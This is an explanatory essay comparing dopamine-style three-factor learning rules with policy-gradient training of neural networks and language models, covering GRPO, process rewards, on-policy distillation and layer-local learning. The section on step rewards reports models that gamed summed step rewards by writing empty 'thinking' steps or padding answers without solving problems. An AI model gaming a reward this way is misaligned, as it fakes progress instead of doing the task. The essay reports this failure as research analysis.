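Williams also worked out the version that deep learning uses, in which only the output is random. Backpropagation through the hidden layers then supplies the neuron-specific factor:

Δwᵢⱼ = η(R − b)gᵢhⱼ, with gᵢ = ∂ln π(a)/∂zᵢ.

At a softmax output, gₖ is tₖ − pₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. This is the classifier's output error with the sign reversed and the chosen action in place of the correct label. The backward pass therefore computes how to make the chosen action more likely, even if it was a bad one. The factor R − b scales the change and reverses it when the reward falls below the baseline.

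The two-output network from the BrainProp example shows how the factors combine. Output A is h₁ − h₂, output B is h₁ + h₂, both weights are 0.5, and only A earns a reward of 1. A softmax turns the outputs of 0 and 1 into probabilities of 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.27. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Chosen action | R − b | g₁ | g₂ | New w₁ | New w₂ |
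|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.73 | 0 | −1.46 | 0.5 | 0.393 |
| B | −0.27 | 0 | +0.54 | 0.5 | 0.486 |

The weight w₂ falls whichever action the network chooses, because g₂ and R − b both change sign between the two actions. This is the right change, since B exceeds A by 2h₂. The first neuron raises both outputs equally, so it can't affect the choice and its weight stays the same.

### Where the likeness to dopamine ends

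*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) describes how applying the policy gradient to a neuron that spikes at random gives a three-factor rule with R − b as the third factor. The rule's eligibility trace grows when the two connected neurons fire together more often than the input alone would predict.

| Term | Spiking neuron | Deep network |
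|---|---|---|
| Presynaptic factor | Recent spikes of the sending neuron | Activity hⱼ of the sending unit |
| Neuron-specific factor | How far the neuron's firing exceeded its expected level | Backpropagated gradient gᵢ of the chosen action's log-probability |
| Scalar | Reward minus baseline, carried by a neuromodulator | Reward minus baseline, applied by the training program |
| Bridge over the delay | Fading eligibility trace | Stored or recomputed activity, which doesn't fade |
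| Source of variation | Every neuron | The choice of action |

A training program multiplies the output error for each action by that action's R − b, and then runs the backward pass. A hidden neuron therefore receives only the product, and no weight receives the reward as a separate signal. For a single action, scaling the error before or after the backward pass gives the same result, which is why BrainProp can deliver the error and R − b separately. But training usually combines many actions in one backward pass, each with its own R − b, so no single number broadcast to the weights afterwards could replace the separate scalings.

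The neuron-specific factors also contain different information. A spiking neuron can compute how unusual its own firing was, but not whether that firing mattered downstream. Williams pointed out that such rules ignore how the neurons are connected. The gradient gᵢ includes those connections, and as in BrainProp, only the choice of action adds noise.

### One reward for a thousand tokens

A language model takes an action each time it produces a token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the policy gradient is

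Δw = η(R − b) Σₜ ∂ln π(yₜ)/∂w,

where yₜ is the token at position t. A checker marks the final result as right or wrong, and all 1,000 tokens get the same multiplier. If a slip at token 400 made the answer wrong, training also lowers the probability of the 399 sound tokens before it. Williams noticed this weakness in networks that run over many time steps. REINFORCE was especially slow there, because it spread credit evenly over the whole past.

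A toy case shows how much noise this adds. Suppose each token is a fair coin toss controlled by its own weight, and the answer is right exactly when token 400 is heads. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, R − b is +0.5 or −0.5. The slope for each token is also +0.5 for heads or −0.5 for tails. For token 400 the two signs always agree, so the product is always +0.25. For the other 999 tokens it is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. With one answer, the useless part of the step is about 32 times as long as the useful part. Averaging over 64 answers reduces this to about four times, and averaging over about a thousand makes the two parts equal.

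Real answers are less extreme, because a language model gives most tokens a probability near 1. At a probability of 0.99, the output error is only 0.01, so even a large multiplier has little effect. Most of the learning happens at the uncertain tokens, but the reward does not indicate which of those mattered.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a widely used method of this kind. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it in the following form:

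1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in this case.
2. A reward model scores each answer. Later work often uses a rule-based checker.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number, the advantage, as its multiplier. The program also divides by the answer's length.

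If a checker finds that 16 of the 64 answers to a question are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. For an easier question with 48 right answers, the values are +0.58 and −1.73, so a right answer to the harder question counts three times as much. If all 64 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

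PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the answer, so its baseline can differ from token to token. This network is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train because usually only the last token receives a score. GRPO saves memory by not using a second network, but it needs many answers to each question.

The group average also solves a problem that Frémaux and Gerstner describe for three-factor rules. An animal that learns several tasks in parallel needs a separate average reward for each one. With a single running average, the learning rule treats the difference in difficulty between an easy task and a hard one as an effect of the animal's behaviour, and the animal learns neither task.

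In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the same method on a model almost a hundred times as large, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still builds on it.

### Rewarding each step

Scoring each step of an answer separately should help to locate a mistake. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes work from 2022 and 2023 that trained process reward models on human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical formula, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct. A step with an estimated 90% chance of being correct gets a reward of −0.11, and one with a 50% chance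 gets −0.69.

*DeepSeekMath* also tested rewards for individual steps. Each token's multiplier was the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. A low reward for a wrong step therefore reduces the multipliers for tokens in that step and earlier ones, but not for tokens in later steps.

Adding up step rewards lets a model gain by writing more steps. If a vague remark about the need to think carefully earns +0.5, ten such remarks add 5 to the multiplier of the first token. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports models that learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solved the problem.

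The baseline can cause the opposite failure. Suppose two answers each have a total step reward of 1, and the program subtracts a baseline of 0.2 for every step. An answer with two steps keeps 0.6, while one with ten steps ends at −1. In the *Stop Summation* experiments, some models ended up writing a single step, and others none. In one run that combined step rewards with a check of the final answer, doubling the step rewards preceded a sharp fall in both reward and accuracy at training step 365. *Stop Summation* proposes using the lowest step reward instead of the sum, so that extra harmless steps cannot raise an answer's reward.

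Other groups had similar trouble. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps, or used very few steps, without getting more answers right. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing an answer into steps, and scored the steps with another language model, with fixed rules and with measures of uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A design that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not work for logic.

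These failures come mostly from the scorer and from how programs combine its scores, so they don't show that information about steps is useless. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that process reward models often rely on superficial consistency instead of the logic that connects the steps. Final-answer rewards have a different flaw, because they reward a guessed answer as much as a derived one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this teaches models to guess an answer and then check it. The paper presents this as a conjecture and does not test it by training models with different rewards.

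### A teacher's probability for each token

A stronger language model can supply a signal for every token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the multiplier for token t as

Aₜ = ln π_T(yₜ) − ln π_S(yₜ),

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_S the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the multiplier is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.03, the multiplier is −2.30. Aₜ takes the place of R − b in the policy gradient, so an answer of 1,000 tokens now has 1,000 multipliers. Each one is still a broadcast in the neuroscientist's sense, because every neuron's gradient for that token shares it.

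The logarithm can make some multipliers very large. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.0001, the multiplier is −8.5, about twelve times the size of the +0.69 above. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) reports that the raw signal is prone to exploding gradients, and normalises it.

The other weakness is that the multiplier measures agreement with the teacher, not success. It may be high for a shortcut that the student can't finish, or low for an unusual route that would have worked. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the teacher's signal as a reward whose reliability researchers must check on the student's own answers.

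Several methods from 2026 use the task reward to correct the teacher. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each action the teacher proposes by how much it would change the student's own chance of success. An action that would lower that chance gets a negative weight. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) finds the weights by trial:

1. Every token starts with the same weight, and the student takes a temporary training step on the teacher's signal.
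2. The changed student writes new answers, which receive a task reward.
3. The program differentiates this reward back through the temporary step, to estimate whether more weight on each token would have helped.
4. It raises or lowers the weights accordingly, by at most 1, and discards the temporary step.
5. The original student takes the real step with the new weights.

Here the reward controls how strongly another teaching signal changes the network, much as a neuromodulator sets the size of synaptic changes. But the reward acts separately on each token, and computing it requires an extra round of generating answers and differentiating.

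### A prediction error for every layer

All these methods still backpropagate through the whole network. Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, removed backpropagation between layers to test whether dopamine-like errors could coordinate learning without it. In standard deep Q-learning, a network predicts the future reward for each action at its output and backpropagates the temporal-difference error in its prediction. In their method, Artificial Dopamine, every layer makes its own predictions, computes its own error and changes only its own weights. The network acts on the average of the layers' predictions.

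Layer l predicts the value of action a as

Qₗ(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(a)hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the activity of neuron i and uᵢ(a) an attention weight that the layer computes from its input. If D is the layer's temporal-difference error for the chosen action, the change to an input weight is proportional to

D uᵢ(a) φ′(zᵢ)xⱼ.

The error D is the same for the whole layer, but the attention weight makes the product neuron-specific. The formula therefore requires each neuron's own contribution to the layer's prediction as well as D, although Guan and colleagues present the method as evidence that distributed errors alone may be enough. Like BrainProp, the method combines a broadcast with a neuron-specific signal, but here the neuron-specific signal stays within the layer. No error passes between layers, although each layer sends its activity to the layer below at the next time step.

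The researchers tested the method on 14 tasks: five simplified Atari games, five simulated robots and four classic control problems such as balancing a pole. On the Atari games, it matched deep Q-learning on Breakout, did slightly better on Asterix and Freeway, and did worse on Seaquest and Space Invaders. On the robot tasks, it came close to two stronger algorithms, SAC and TD-MPC2, but needed slightly more experience. On the classic problems, it learned more stably than deep Q-learning and scored higher.

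The downward connections were essential for the harder games. Without them, performance collapsed on Seaquest and Asterix, and a single layer also failed on both. In Seaquest, a submarine earns points by shooting enemies but has to surface for oxygen. The reduced versions surfaced almost at random, whereas the full network learned to surface for oxygen even when that meant giving up points.

Wu and Ren (2025), in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, changed how each layer makes its prediction. Each layer receives a candidate action as part of its input, and the spread of its output values serves as the predicted reward. The size of the layer's output therefore no longer depends on the number of possible actions. The table gives their average scores over five runs per game.

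| Game | Deep Q-learning | Guan and colleagues' method | Wu and Ren's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 55.9 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Breakout | 27.1 | 63.8 | 87.8 |
| Space Invaders | 188.0 | 363.5 | 545.0 |
| Seaquest | 38.0 | 27.8 | 96.5 |
| Asterix | 13.6 | 22.0 | 35.3 |

Wu and Ren's method beat deep Q-learning on every game. In their tests, Guan and colleagues' older method more than doubled deep Q-learning's score on Breakout and beat it on Space Invaders, whereas Guan and colleagues had reported a tie and a loss. Wu and Ren say they followed the same implementation of deep Q-learning, so the baseline seems sensitive to details, and small differences in score mean little.

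The robot tasks are a harder test. Wu and Ren report that their method beats backpropagation on most tasks. That is true against TD-MPC2 but not against SAC, which scored higher on four of the five tasks (895 to 771 on Walker Run, for example) and lower only on Hopper Hop (319 to 516). All these networks have only three small, fully connected layers. Guan and colleagues' method also needs more weights for every extra action, and they did not try it on the robots with the most joints. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so their method would need major changes to work there.

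### Two readings of Etter's claim

Etter's survey does not discuss training AI models with reinforcement learning. If its claim is that AI seldom multiplies one broadcast number by a neuron-specific signal, the policy gradient is a clear counterexample, and DeepSeek used policy gradients to train one of the largest open models.

The claim is much stronger if it means that the two signals seldom reach the synapses by separate routes, the way dopamine and dendritic input are thought to. In GRPO and on-policy distillation, the scalar is already part of the error that each neuron receives, and even the finer signals are just more numbers multiplied in at the output. Artificial Dopamine and BrainProp keep the two signals separate, but researchers have tried them only on small networks and tasks.

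Delivering the reward separately from the feedback could matter if the reward arrived after the feedback had ended, if different layers needed different scalars, or if the feedback was too imprecise to convey the size of the error. Brains probably face all three conditions, and most deep networks face none.
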